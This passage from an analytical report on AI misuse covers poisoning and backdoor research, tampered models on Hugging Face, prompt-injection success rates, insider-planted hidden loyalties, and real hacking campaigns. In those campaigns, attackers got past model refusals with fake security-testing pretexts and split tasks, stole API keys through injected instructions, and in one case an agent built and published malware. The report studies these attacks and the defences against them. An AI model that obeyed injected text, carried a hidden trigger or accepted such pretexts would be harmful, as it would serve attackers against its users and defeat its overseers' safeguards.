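Subversion therefore needs its own attack tree, with the goal of making someone else's model misbehave at the top and four routes below it. The attacker can plant bad examples in the training data, get victims to install a tampered model, put hostile text where a working AI agent will read it, or use one of the developer's employees who can change the training or the weights. On every route, the model can do damage only through the files and tools the victim gives it, or through people who trust its output.

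### Poisoned training data

Developers train models largely on text from the public web, which anyone can add to. Researchers had assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed share of that text, such as 0.1%. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), a paper from AISI, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, reports that 250 documents were enough to poison a model trained on 260 billion tokens. A 0.1% share would have required about 155,000 such documents.

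The team trained 72 models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into their training text. The documents were designed to make a model write gibberish whenever it met a certain trigger phrase. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest models' training text. The models wrote normally without the trigger, so ordinary testing would probably miss the attack.

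Gibberish is mostly a nuisance, but the team also tested a more dangerous trigger by fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B to refuse harmful requests unless the trigger phrase followed. The number of poisoned examples again mattered far more than their share of the data, even when the team increased the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000.

The study can't show that 250 documents would compromise a current frontier model, because today's leading models are many times larger than any it tested. Souly and colleagues also didn't give the models poisoned to produce gibberish the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant, and that training might stop the trigger from working. In a related test, where the trigger made a model switch from English to German, further training on clean text slowly weakened the effect. Anthropic says earlier researchers found it harder to plant insecure code or a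 safety bypass than gibberish.

Bengio and colleagues take the result to suggest that poisoning could take far fewer resources than defending against it. Anthropic calls poisoning "somewhat defense-favored", because the attacker has to commit to the documents first and the developer can then inspect both the data and the model. It also says that the main obstacle for attackers has always been getting their text into a training set at all, rather than the number of documents needed. That may not be very hard with public text. Souly and colleagues cite a 2023 estimate that an attacker could alter up to 6.5% of Wikipedia, which would be about 0.27% of one widely used training set. The larger uncertainty is whether the planted behaviour would survive in a finished model and do anything useful for the attacker.

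Later research by Fogel and colleagues (2026) planted triggers by altering the settings packaged with a model, without touching its training data or weights. They tested this on 18 models, and their triggers could hijack an agent's use of its tools (described in Düzgün, 2026, *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*). An attacker who can get people to download a model file therefore has little need to poison its training data.

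### Tampered models on public sites

On 26 November 2026, Düzgün scanned all 3.27 million public model repositories on Hugging Face and found five malicious models from two accounts. Two contained a hidden program that gives an intruder control of a Windows computer. The other three were designed to make coding agents download and run a script.

By the next day, people had downloaded the five models 2,428 times. Düzgün's headline calls these downloads victims, but the article acknowledges that downloads aren't people, and *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (Cornelißen, 2026) points out that nobody knows how many computers the attackers infected. Loading the files did no harm by itself. The user had to run a command that the model printed or have given an agent permission to run commands. According to ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026), the two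 models with the hidden program accounted for 1,946 of the downloads. Copies downloaded before 26 November, when the uploader added a trigger, contained the program but nothing to start it.

The uploaders advertised all five models as uncensored, so the people they exposed were looking for models without safeguards. Some may have wanted to misuse them, while others were probably hobbyists or security testers. If Hugging Face still had about as many uncensored models as Stokel-Walker reported for July, roughly one in 1,300 of them was malicious, compared with one in 650,000 of all models on the site. This adds a small risk to an otherwise free route to misuse. Hugging Face had disabled all five by 29 November, but Cornelißen found a copy of one still available on another site.

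Other campaigns reached ordinary users. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository* (2026) describes a fake copy of an OpenAI privacy tool that installed password-stealing software and had over 200,000 downloads. *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму. На Hugging Face обнаружили массовую подмену* (Antipov, 2026) reports that Pluto Security found 31 malicious repositories posing as small versions of Qwen2, a Chinese open-weight model, with more than 32,000 downloads in total. The most popular contained no model, only software that mined cryptocurrency for the attacker, and Hugging Face's automatic scans missed it.

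Pluto Security estimated that the attacker earned about $5,000, or roughly 16 cents per download. A criminal who needs a profit can't spend much on a campaign that pays so little. But such campaigns are getting cheaper to run. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) describes an agent running on GPT-5.4 that built malicious models and published them itself. Hugging Face disabled the agent's 13 repositories the same day, and investigators found no real victims. Attackers also target the add-ons that agents use, and The Next Web (2026) reports that one campaign planted 341 malicious ones in a public registry.

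Most of these attackers used a model's name as bait for ordinary malware. Someone could instead alter a model's weights so that it writes subtly insecure code. An altered model can even behave normally until a user compresses it to run on a smaller computer. A scan of a model's packaging, such as Düzgün's, wouldn't detect altered weights, so the small number of malicious models in the November scan is weak evidence about this kind of tampering.

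### Hostile text fed to agents

An AI agent may treat an instruction hidden in a web page, email or document it reads as if the user had given it. Security researchers call this prompt injection. The attacker needs access only to something the agent will read, not to the model or its supplier.

Bengio and colleagues found that attackers given ten tries succeeded about half the time against major models released up to July 2025. Developers have reported much lower rates in 2026, though not in every setting. The figures below come from developers' reports, as described by VentureBeat, Digital Applied (2026), The Decoder and Cross (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*.

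| Source | Model | Test | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| VentureBeat | Claude Opus 4.6 | Restricted coding tasks | 0% in 200 tries |
| VentureBeat | Claude Opus 4.6 | Operating a computer through its screen, with safeguards | 57.1% by the 200th try |
| Digital Applied | Claude Opus 4.8 | Coding, against attacks that adapt | 2.09% |
| Digital Applied | Claude Fable 5 | Coding, against attacks that adapt | 0.41% |
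| The Decoder | Claude Opus 5 | Web browsing, 129 scenarios | 0% |
| The Decoder | Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan's general test | 2.0% after 15 tries |
| Cross | GPT-6 Sol | Instructions in outside content | about 2.9% |

An attack's success can depend as much on the setting as on the model. When Opus 4.6 operated a computer through its screen without safeguards, 17.8% of attacks succeeded on the first try and 78.6% succeeded within 200 tries. If every try had an independent 17.8% chance of success, an attacker would almost certainly have succeeded within 30. Some tasks evidently resist repeated attacks while others are easy to attack, so an attacker may gain more by finding a weak task than by retrying the same one.

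In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reported results similar to or better than Opus 5's on every prompt injection test it covered. Anthropic also found that Opus 5.5 was more likely than its predecessors to follow some malicious instructions.

A low attack success rate on a fixed test may be weak evidence of how a skilled attacker would do. *The safety number that was zero until someone tried* (Heaton, 2026) describes tests of Auto Mode, a setting in Anthropic's coding agent that replaces requests for the user's approval with an automatic safety check. An outside firm ran 72 attack scenarios ten times each and never succeeded. The security researcher Johann Rehberger then designed a targeted attack that worked roughly 60–80% of the time on a small sample. The two results are compatible because the 720 failures show only that those 72 attacks rarely or never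 work.

According to OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026), the company's latest models had saturated the common tests, so it trained an automated attacker to find new weaknesses. *FrontierBreach*, a test from PromptArmor, which sells AI security services, contains successful attacks on frontier models from every provider, including Google's Gemini 4 Carbon.

Hostile text can also be useful to an attacker even if it rarely works, because they can write it once and leave it where thousands of agents will read it. Many of those agents run the same model, so text that works on one may work on most of them.

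### Insiders and hidden loyalties

Copying a model's weights leaves the original unchanged, but an employee who can alter the model's training could give it a hidden loyalty. The model would serve its users normally but favour a particular person, company or state when it mattered. The developer would then deliver the altered model to all its customers.

Some evidence suggests that an insider could plant a narrow version of this. Hubinger and colleagues (2024) trained models to misbehave under certain conditions and found that the behaviour could survive later safety training, especially in large models. An insider might have the same access as those researchers did. In Souly and colleagues' fine-tuning experiment, the poisoned Llama did about as well as a clean version on standard ability tests, so such tests wouldn't reveal the change. Developers often buy fine-tuning data from outside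 contractors, and an attacker might only have to infiltrate one contractor, although researchers have studied this route less.

But all these experiments planted only a fixed response to a fixed signal, which falls far short of planting a loyalty. A loyalty would have to guide the model in situations the insider couldn't list in advance, and stay hidden while many people tested and used the model. The insider might also have to plant it again in each new model without colleagues noticing.

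Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) concludes that the risk from "deliberately engineered misalignment" is low, but this is the company's judgement of its own staff and systems, and outsiders can't easily check it. The report lists reviews of proposed code changes among the company's controls for blocking harmful actions by its own models. These reviews would also hinder a disloyal engineer.

### Which route is cheapest

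Nobody has worked out what these routes cost, as FAR.AI did for jailbreaks, so any ranking is rough. Hostile text is probably the cheapest to try, since it can cost as little as publishing a web page. A tampered model comes next. The attacker needs malware and a free account, but reaches only people willing to trust an unknown uploader.

Writing 250 documents is also cheap, but the chance that they would make a frontier model do anything more harmful than produce gibberish is unknown and may be very low. The attacker must also wait months for a developer to train on the documents.

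Using an insider is the hardest route for most attackers, who would have to get someone hired or recruit an existing employee, and risk exposure either way. A state might still choose it because an insider could affect everyone who uses a leading model, while hostile text and fake uploads reach only some users.

### Which controls apply

| Control | Hostile text | Tampered model | Poisoned data | Insider |
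|---|---|---|---|---|
| Records of where training data came from | no | no | partly | partly |
| Signed model files | no | yes, if users check the signer | no | no |
| Review of changes to training | no | no | partly | yes |
| Limits on what an agent may do | yes | yes | yes | yes |

A digital signature lets users confirm who published a model and that nobody has changed it since. It would have exposed the fake OpenAI tool to anyone who checked. But a developer will also sign a model that contains poisoned data or an insider's changes. Cornelißen makes the same point about file fingerprints, which show that a file is unchanged but not that it is harmless.

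Most safeguards that developers advertise against misuse do little here, because the victim's requests are harmless. Bans and identity checks apply to the host's customers, who in this case are the victims. Developers can partly defend against hostile text by training models to ignore instructions in what they read and by filtering that material. The falling success rates of these attacks suggest that this helps.

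Limits on an agent's access work on all four routes because they don't depend on how the attacker subverted the model. An agent that can't send data out can't leak a customer's files, whether a web page or a disloyal engineer subverted it. These limits don't stop a model from writing insecure code, so someone still has to review what it writes. A malicious download may also attack the computer before any agent starts, so users need to open unfamiliar models on an isolated machine.

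Limits also make agents less useful, and developers are under pressure to loosen them. Anthropic made Auto Mode the default in mid-August, about two weeks before Heaton described Rehberger's attack on it.

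## What real attackers have been seen to do

In most of the detailed cases published since late 2025, the attackers used hosted models, usually Claude, even though price tests suggest that few would use closed models. Closed models may refuse requests or ban accounts, while an attacker who wants help breaking into networks can download a stripped copy of GLM-5.3 for free.

### Attacks through hosted models

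In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that a suspected Chinese state group had used Claude to try to spy on about 30 organisations. SiliconANGLE (2025) reports that Claude did 80–90% of the work, from scanning networks to packaging stolen data, but that only a few of the intrusions succeeded. Anthropic said the attackers had posed as security testers and split the work into harmless-looking pieces. So even a suspected state group seems to have preferred these two easy ways around a closed model's refusals over stealing the model's weights.

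Anthropic described five more hacking campaigns in its September 2026 misuse report, two of them for espionage. A Russian group, whose activity matches public reporting on the hacking team Midnight Blizzard, targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. Its AI agents checked whether security products had detected its malware and, if so, rebuilt the malware until it was no longer detected. A Chinese-speaking group in Hunan, which included two undergraduates, targeted about 50 organisations and had Claude search for unknown flaws in security products even while its members were away.

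Criminals use hosted models in much the same way. SOCRadar's *INC and The Gentlemen Ransomware* (2026) describes an operation by affiliates (partners who carry out attacks under a group's name) of two ransomware groups. They targeted an estimated 62 organisations, according to The Hacker News' *Exposed Infrastructure Reveals How Ransomware Affiliates Used AI Agents to Execute Intrusions* (2026). AI agents carried out the intrusions, and a human approved each step. The agents ran on commercial models reached through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models. When a model refused, the operator usually presented the request as part of an authorised security test instead of switching to another model.

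Other attackers used AI coding tools. The Hacker News' *CyberXero Uses Claude Code in Campaign That Stole Over 628,000 Ukrainian Records* (2026) reports that an attacker called CyberXero used Anthropic's coding agent to get into 429 website admin panels, and took the records from four organisations. Paganini's *CyberXero Used 51 AI Agents to Steal 628,000 Ukrainian Records* (2026) adds that some of the data concerned energy infrastructure. In August 2026 the security firm Gambit found that Russian-speaking extortionists had used Cursor, a coding tool owned by SpaceX, to break into seven organisations, according to Claims Journal's *How One Hacker Used AI Agents And A Few Thousand Bucks* (2026).

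### Stolen and resold access

In the other three campaigns Anthropic described, the attackers used stolen API keys. An API key is a secret code that lets a customer's software send requests to a model, and the company bills the customer for every request made with it.

Criminals linked to the extortion group ShinyHunters found AI keys while stealing from their victims, and used one to attack other organisations for about three weeks. A French-speaking hacktivist used only stolen keys for a month, rotating between them so that the traffic blended in with the owners' own. The hacktivist targeted 42 political parties, media outlets and related organisations, and broke into at least 14.

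The third attacker, a Russian-speaking criminal who had previously robbed hotel booking platforms, planted instructions in material that an AI company's automated testing system would read. The instructions caused the system to reveal its keys to several providers' models, which gave the attacker the means to misuse those models too. The attacker then tried similar techniques on about 30 AI companies in four days, hoping to reach a Claude model that Anthropic hadn't released. More than a dozen attempts to reach it failed.

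A stolen key can make using a hosted model cheaper than running an open one. Renting an eight-GPU server to run a stripped GLM-5.3 costs about $16 an hour, or roughly $8,000 for three weeks, while the ShinyHunters affiliates paid nothing for three weeks of Claude. A stolen key also identifies the thief as its owner, so checks at sign-up don't stop the thief, and any suspicion falls first on the owner. The best defence is probably for customers to guard their keys and for hosts to notice when an account's behaviour suddenly changes.

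Attackers who can't steal a key can buy one. Anthropic describes brokers who supply stolen keys to unofficial resellers, who use each key until it stops working. But one group that offered cheap access to Claude secretly sent its customers' requests to a different model and stole the customers' Anthropic logins to sell to other resellers.

Thieves also want the accounts themselves. In October 2026, attackers broke into accounts at OpenCode, an AI coding platform, and spent the users' money. Forlini (2026), in *Powerful new AI models are behind a growing wave of cyber attacks*, reports that the theft affected 1.4% of users, some of whom lost as much as $1,700.

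### Criminals and open-weight models

A security consultant told Axios that within about a week of GLM-5.2's release in June 2026, hackers on Russian-language forums were discussing how easy it was to get past its safeguards. Axios also reports that some found a very basic cover story was enough. A ransomware analyst added that criminals who used to buy purpose-built malicious models or stolen keys from one another could now make their own tools from GLM-5.2.

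Forum talk shows that criminals are interested in using AI, but not that their attacks succeed. The same consultant, Jason Baker of GuidePoint Security, said that much of the AI-made malware researchers had found wasn't "that good right now", and that most criminals lacked the skill to use AI at the scale they wanted.

Leaked chats from The Gentlemen, one of the two ransomware groups in SOCRadar's report, are better evidence because the members weren't writing for an audience. Check Point Research's *Thus Spoke The Gentlemen* describes a partial leak of the group's internal channels. According to KELA (2026), members discussed Qwen, DeepSeek, Kimi and models with their refusals removed, mainly for coding and technical questions. One member had built a control panel with AI in three days but warned that somebody still had to understand and correct the output.

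Ransom-ISAC's timeline of the leak shows members sharing an uncensored version of Qwen in April 2026 and renting a GPU to analyse data. Criminals may prefer to sort through stolen files with a private model because a company hosting the model might recognise the files. People working under The Gentlemen's name therefore used open-weight models for some jobs and OpenRouter for intrusions.

At least one attacker relied mainly on open-weight models. Unit 42, the research team at security company Palo Alto Networks, describes someone who directed DeepSeek through Telegram messages. DeepSeek looked for targets, gathered exploit tools and started attacks without further help, although the confirmed damage came from attacks the attacker carried out by hand. The attacker had also set up Qwen, GLM, Kimi and MiniMax, and made only limited use of Western services.

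Another attacker combined the two kinds of model. Nexus Briefing (2026) reports that Amazon found one person or group had used DeepSeek and Claude to compromise over 600 FortiGate firewalls in 55 countries in five weeks.

### The attacks of October 2026

The best-documented attack of "Black October" began on 25 September, when a Chinese-speaking hacker sent AI agents to attack online shops in the US, Canada, Australia and Japan. Snorre Fagerland of the security company NorForge could watch the attack because the hacker had left a control system, an open-source platform called Cairn, exposed to the internet.

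The hacker's instructions were fewer than 100 Chinese characters long. By mid-October the agents had tried more than 1,200 sites and broken into sites belonging to over 100 companies, including the tractor maker Deere. A successful break-in typically took about 23 hours. Fagerland estimated that the campaign used $5,000 worth of tokens, or about $50 per success, and was impressed by some of the agents' techniques. Reuters couldn't establish how much data the hacker took. Deere found no sign that anyone had reached sensitive information, and SharkNinja, another victim, said the affected site held only product support material.

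The agents appeared to use a mixture of DeepSeek and Claude Code. DeepSeek publishes its models' weights but also sells hosted access to them, and Claims Journal didn't report whether the hacker ran a model privately or used a hosted one. Fagerland's pricing of the campaign in tokens doesn't settle this, because although hosts charge by the token, anyone can do the same calculation for a privately run model.

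Much of the alarm that month was about newly disclosed flaws in widely used software. Lambert names PHP2Shell and GitLab and mentions a security incident at the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. Disclosures alone don't show whether anyone exploited the flaws or which models helped find them.

No public evidence links any of the October incidents to an open-weight model running on an attacker's own machines. The Cairn campaign comes closest because it seems to have used an open-weight model in some form. GLM-5.3, the model that worried people most, had been public for only about two months by the end of October. Investigators also often can't tell from a victim's computers which model an attacker used. They identified the models used in the Cairn campaign and by the ransomware affiliates because careless operators had exposed their own servers.

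### Why attackers still use hosted models

The table sorts the 12 hacking campaigns above by route. It leaves out The Gentlemen's chats, which are about general use of AI, and the OpenCode theft, where the model the attackers used is unknown.

| Route | Campaigns | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted models, through the attackers' own accounts or by unspecified access | Suspected Chinese state group, Russian espionage group, Hunan group, ransomware affiliates, CyberXero, Cursor extortionists | 6 |
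| Hosted models, at least partly with stolen keys | ShinyHunters affiliates, French-speaking hacktivist, hotel-booking thief | 3 |
| Claude and DeepSeek together | Cairn hacker, FortiGate attacker | 2 |
| Mainly DeepSeek | Unit 42's attacker | 1 |

False pretexts don't have their own row because attackers can combine them with any kind of access. The suspected Chinese state group and the ransomware affiliates both used one. Neither seems to have needed anything as elaborate as the universal jailbreaks whose cost FAR.AI estimated.

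Part of the pattern comes from who reported the cases. Anthropic disclosed six, all involving Claude, as expected when a provider reports misuse of its own models. Of the six that others reported, three involved DeepSeek. Twelve cases are too few for a reliable percentage, and Anthropic says it chose its examples because they were notable or new. But open-weight models are clearly more common among attackers than a provider's reports suggest. Outside investigators probably undercount them too, because someone who runs a model privately and secures the server leaves very little to find.

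Attackers still used hosted closed models in most of the outside cases, so they must have had other reasons to choose them. One is that the safeguards on ordinary hacking help are weak enough for attackers to tolerate. If rewording a refused request takes a minute, the ransomware affiliates had little to gain from moving to another model. The minimum-cost rule would predict this once the effort of switching is included.

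Convenience and hardware probably matter too. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, told Forlini that open-weight models are cheaper for attackers but potentially harder to set up. A tool like Claude Code comes with its scaffold already built. Renting an eight-GPU server for the three weeks of the Cairn hacker's campaign would have cost about $8,000, more than the $5,000 in tokens the whole campaign used. An attacker can avoid that cost by paying a host to run an open-weight model. Those hosts could be a point of control, but none in Epoch's Firefox experiment blocked the work.

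Better ability is a weaker explanation than it seems. Closed models were ahead for nearly all of the period Anthropic's report covers, which ends in August, the month Z.ai released GLM-5.3. But most of these attackers weren't using abilities that only the best models had. Anthropic says the attacks relied mainly on familiar weaknesses such as stolen passwords, unpatched devices and phishing. In one of the ransomware affiliates' intrusions, one reused password opened the victim's remote access, servers, backups and security systems. A stronger model may still have helped by making fewer mistakes over a long run.

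Habit could explain some of the rest, but this is hard to test. The ransomware affiliates may have been reluctant to switch models out of habit, or just because it was so easy to reword a request. Several attackers already had more than one model set up, so they could switch quickly if closed models became much harder to use for ordinary hacking.

### What bans and detection achieved

Anthropic says it disrupted every operation in its September report, banned accounts, and shared what it learned with the authorities and other companies. Earlier in the year, it analysed 832 accounts it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, including only those with enough detail to study. Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026) reports that 67.3% of them, about 560, had used AI for offensive tools such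 as malware. Detection therefore catches many attackers, but nobody knows how many it misses.

Bans often come late. One ShinyHunters affiliate went from a single stolen developer token to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours, and in another breach bulk theft began within hours of first access. At that speed, an attacker who lasts three weeks on a stolen key can steal from many organisations before being banned. In these cases, bans seem to have shortened campaigns more than they prevented them.

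Bans may work better against propaganda, because a host can see the material being written before anyone publishes it. Anthropic removed an account belonging to a French advertising agency that ran about 70 fake news sites for paying clients. The network had published at least 8,913 articles, but most of those Anthropic identified had attracted little visible attention. Influence campaigns often fail to find an audience even without bans, so the ban may be only partly responsible for the network's limited reach.

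Refusals sometimes changed what attackers did without stopping them. In a Russian influence operation in the Central African Republic, the operator asked Claude to name real people as militants to provoke action against them. Claude refused, so the operator attributed the claims to anonymous sources instead.

The clearest success is that Anthropic found no malicious hacking on its strongest models, Fable and Mythos, only on the weaker Haiku, Sonnet and Opus. It credits extra safeguards. The hotel-booking thief's failed attempts to reach an unreleased model suggest that restricting access also helps. But Anthropic can report only what it detected, and the weaker models were good enough for these attackers to do serious damage.

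A provider also can't see what people do after it bans them. Some probably give up, while others open a new account, steal a key or download an open-weight model. Without knowing how many do each, we can't tell how much displacement the bans cause.

### Boko Haram's use of chatbots

The best evidence on terrorists comes from *God Has Helped Us, and So Will AI*, a study of the Nigerian jihadist group Boko Haram by Antonia Juelich of the University of Cambridge. ASIS International's *Terrorist Groups Use AI as a Battle Consultant* dates it to 10 July 2026. Juelich held 57 face-to-face interviews with 27 former members, according to HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks*. The former members said both main factions used AI to help with weapons, plan attacks, avoid detection and review missions afterwards.

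In eNCA's *From bombmaking to motorcycle tweaks*, Juelich told AFP that the factions had dedicated AI units and held training on how to use chatbots. The Decoder's *Terrorist groups are using every major AI chatbot for attack planning* lists ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek among the chatbots they used. It also says that the Islamic State group had reportedly offered training in getting past safeguards since 2023, and had taught Boko Haram commanders.

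Five of those six come from American companies whose chatbots most people use through an app. One former member told Juelich that fighters typed their questions or spoke them aloud, according to ADF Magazine, which quotes the study. That sounds much more like using an ordinary app than running a private copy of an open-weight model. If so, the companies hosting the models had a chance to notice. Training a few commanders to get past safeguards also spreads the skill with little effort, since they can teach everyone else.

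The study relies on interviews with former members, who may misremember or exaggerate. "Trial and error can kill you. AI gives you accuracy," one former fighter said, as quoted in Washington Examiner's *How Boko Haram adopted artificial intelligence* (2026). That explains why a bomb-maker would value reliable advice, but interviews can't establish whether a chatbot's advice was correct or how much it added to what the group's foreign trainers already knew.

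The age of the evidence is also unclear. The Washington Examiner says the interviews took place in 2025 and 2026, while Small Wars Journal's *Is AI Moving From Propaganda to Operations in Terrorist Organizations?* (2026) dates them to 2023 and 2024, with some in 2025. If the earlier dates are right, many of the fighters were describing chatbots that came out before Anthropic and OpenAI introduced layered safeguards in mid-2025. The same requests might fail today, at least on the best-defended models.

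### A forecast of AI-enabled terrorism

Juelich also co-wrote *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, a forecast that Harvard's Belfer Center published on 15 October 2026. In it, Casper, Kamachee, Weinstock and colleagues consider how the first major terrorist attack using AI might happen, whether by cyber, biological or chemical means. In a pre-mortem, people imagine that something has already gone wrong and work back to the likely causes. Casper and colleagues look for those causes in mistakes by AI developers, companies that distribute models, and governments.

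The forecast contains nine predictions that events could prove wrong, and two hypothetical attacks. These are expert judgements based on current evidence about AI and terrorism, and they concern a kind of attack that the authors treat as not yet having happened. The forecast isn't independent confirmation of the Boko Haram study, since Juelich worked on both. Including distributors seems sensible given how the hackers above got their models. A developer can guard its own service well and still have little control over a reseller with stolen keys or a website that offers copies of another company's model with the safeguards removed.

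## Human trials and the steps every route must pass

Suppose an attacker has a model that answers every question because its safeguards failed or somebody removed them. Someone who wants a biological weapon must still turn the answers into a living pathogen, and a hacker must still find a way into the target's computers. Several research groups have tested how much AI helps novices with the biological work by giving it to some people and not to others. They found large gains on computer-based tasks and much smaller ones in the laboratory.

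### Trials at the computer

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in which 57 novices worked on hard biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Some used several leading models from 2025, others had only the internet, and ten people alternated between the two. Accuracy was about 5% with the internet alone and over 17% with AI, or about three and a half times as high. The paper describes this as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure compares odds (the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong).

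On a test of practical virology, novices scored 27.7% with AI and 5.1% without it. Experts without AI scored 22.2%, though they had only 15 to 30 minutes per question. The models alone often scored higher than novices using them, and novices who deferred more to the models tended to score higher.

AI made no clear difference on one long virology exercise, in which novices scored 53.4% with it and 58.2% without. Both groups had received the key research paper, so much of AI's usual advantage may come from finding the right material. Missing instructions and some refusals also affected the result.

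Safeguards seem to have hindered few of the people with AI. In their written responses, 89.6% gave no sign of difficulty getting past them. Some may never have met a refusal, so the figure doesn't show how many broke through a safeguard. It is also weak evidence about today's best-defended models, because only 11% used Claude Opus 4, the first model that Anthropic protected with constitutional classifiers.

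UK AISI ran a narrower test, in which non-experts used AI to write a laboratory protocol for recovering a virus. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that their odds of writing a feasible protocol were 4.7 times those of a group with only the internet. The institute checked its scoring by trying some of the protocols in a laboratory.

A larger study, *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026), found less uplift. In it, 527 non-experts wrote complete attack plans in four fields, using either an unreleased model or a search engine. Experts then graded the plans without knowing which involved AI. The model gave "material uplift" only for radiological weapons, and uplift was smallest in biology. Amazon, whose staff led the study, changed the model's training and filters before release, and the model no longer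 exceeded the thresholds in a repeat test.

Gupta and colleagues counted an improvement as material uplift only if it was statistically significant, covered at least 10% of the scoring scale, and appeared both when people wrote a plan from scratch and when they revised an old one. With about 45 people in each group, a model could give some real help and still fail to meet this standard. A complete plan also has many stages, and AI may help with some of them without making the whole plan much better.

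### The laboratory trial

The best evidence on practical work comes from Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They randomly assigned 153 people with very little laboratory experience to use either the internet and leading models (77 people) or the internet alone (76 people). Everyone had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory, with no teaching except in safety and the use of AI. The models ran without safety classifiers.

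The participants worked with a harmless virus on tasks that resemble the steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing the virus. Four of the participants with AI (5.2%) and five of those without it (6.6%) completed all three.

Because so few people finished, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and it could easily have missed a real benefit. Experts and experienced forecasters had expected 27% of the AI group and 12% of the internet group to finish, so they overestimated both the novices' ability and the models' help.

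AI did seem to help with parts of the work. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, and the AI group succeeded about six days sooner. The AI group also got further on 21 of the 22 steps the team tracked. Across all tasks, the team estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

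Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, probably because videos show people what to do with their hands. Using AI more didn't predict success at growing cells. By contrast, UK AISI reports that novices in its internal studies who consulted the model more were more likely to succeed at hard laboratory tasks, but it has published much less detail about them.

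### What the internet groups measure

These trials measure uplift only because they include people without AI. A novice with a search engine, online textbooks and videos already has a route to the goal, and the internet group's success rate helps show how hard that route is. How dangerous a model seems when it gets 17% of answers right depends on whether people could already get 5% or 16% without it.

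| Trial | People | Task | Result with AI | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 57 | Biology problems | over 17% correct | about 5%, internet only |
| UK AISI | not stated | Writing a protocol | 4.7 times the odds of a feasible one | internet only |
| Gupta and colleagues | 139 in biology | Biological attack plans | no material uplift | search engine |
| Hong and colleagues | 153 | Core laboratory tasks | 5.2% finished | 6.6%, internet only |

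In the laboratory trial, the hands-on work stopped most novices who had only the internet, but about one in 15 finished the core tasks. AI did not measurably raise that rate, so it did not reduce the effort needed per success on this part of the route.

A developer can instead compare its model with another AI model, as the company Reflection did before releasing its model Beam. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), ten novices planned how to reconstruct a dangerous virus with help from Beam, and ten did so with Kimi K3, an open-weight model that attackers could already use. That is the right comparison for Beam's marginal risk. But the report concludes that neither model gives novices material uplift, and a trial can't establish that without an internet-only group. The trial also had only 20 participants and one extreme result, so it couldn't measure the difference between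 the two models precisely.

### Whether newer models would help more

Participants in Hong and colleagues' study used models from mid-2025, and people disagreed about why those models had helped so little. One explanation was that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, the know-how people learn by doing. Another was that the models weren't good enough.

Researchers at SecureBio and RAND went back to the chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks to find out. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans) reports their results, concentrating on the DNA assembly task. Before starting lab work, participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA and a suitable method, which a model should be able to help with. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as choosing correctly, but many of them had asked for several pieces, only some of which were right.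 The notebooks showed that 29 had used the right pieces and the right method. Of those 29, 12 (41%) succeeded.

Bad advice therefore stopped many people before their laboratory skills mattered. If all 60 people who requested materials had chosen correctly and succeeded at the same 41% rate, about 25 would have completed the task instead of 12. That estimate is probably too high, because the people who made the right choices may also have been the most capable. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly written questions better.

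Current models still make many errors. On *BenchBench-Cloning* (2026), a test of planning DNA assembly, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra produced a correct protocol 27% of the time. Given ten attempts at each of 50 tasks, it solved 36 at least once. Its failures were mostly near misses that an experienced biologist would have caught. Ten protocols might include a correct one, but a novice couldn't tell which it was without trying them all.

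Current models probably give novices more laboratory help than those of 2025 did, but nobody can say how much more until someone repeats the trial. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate. The trial also tested only novices. A model might help a trained biologist get further, because a biologist could recognise bad advice and would already know the basic techniques.

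Defenders may be relying too heavily on attackers' inexperience. Jia, Bostock and Mak argue in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that the simplest forms of biological misuse need only basic laboratory skills. Machines may also take over some of the practical work. In *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents*, Turner (2026) describes AutoDNA, a Shanghai laboratory where AI agents plan and run DNA experiments from requests in ordinary language. People still built the laboratory, prepared its materials and fixed some of its failures, and the study doesn't show that a novice could use it for anything dangerous. The operators of such a laboratory could check customers and their requests, much as a DNA supplier can.

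### Screening DNA orders

Hong and colleagues supplied the DNA, cells, chemicals and equipment for the laboratory trial. A real attacker would have to obtain them, and could be stopped at that step. Many laboratories order DNA from companies that make it to a customer's specification. Before shipping an order, the company can check who the customer is and whether the sequence could be dangerous.

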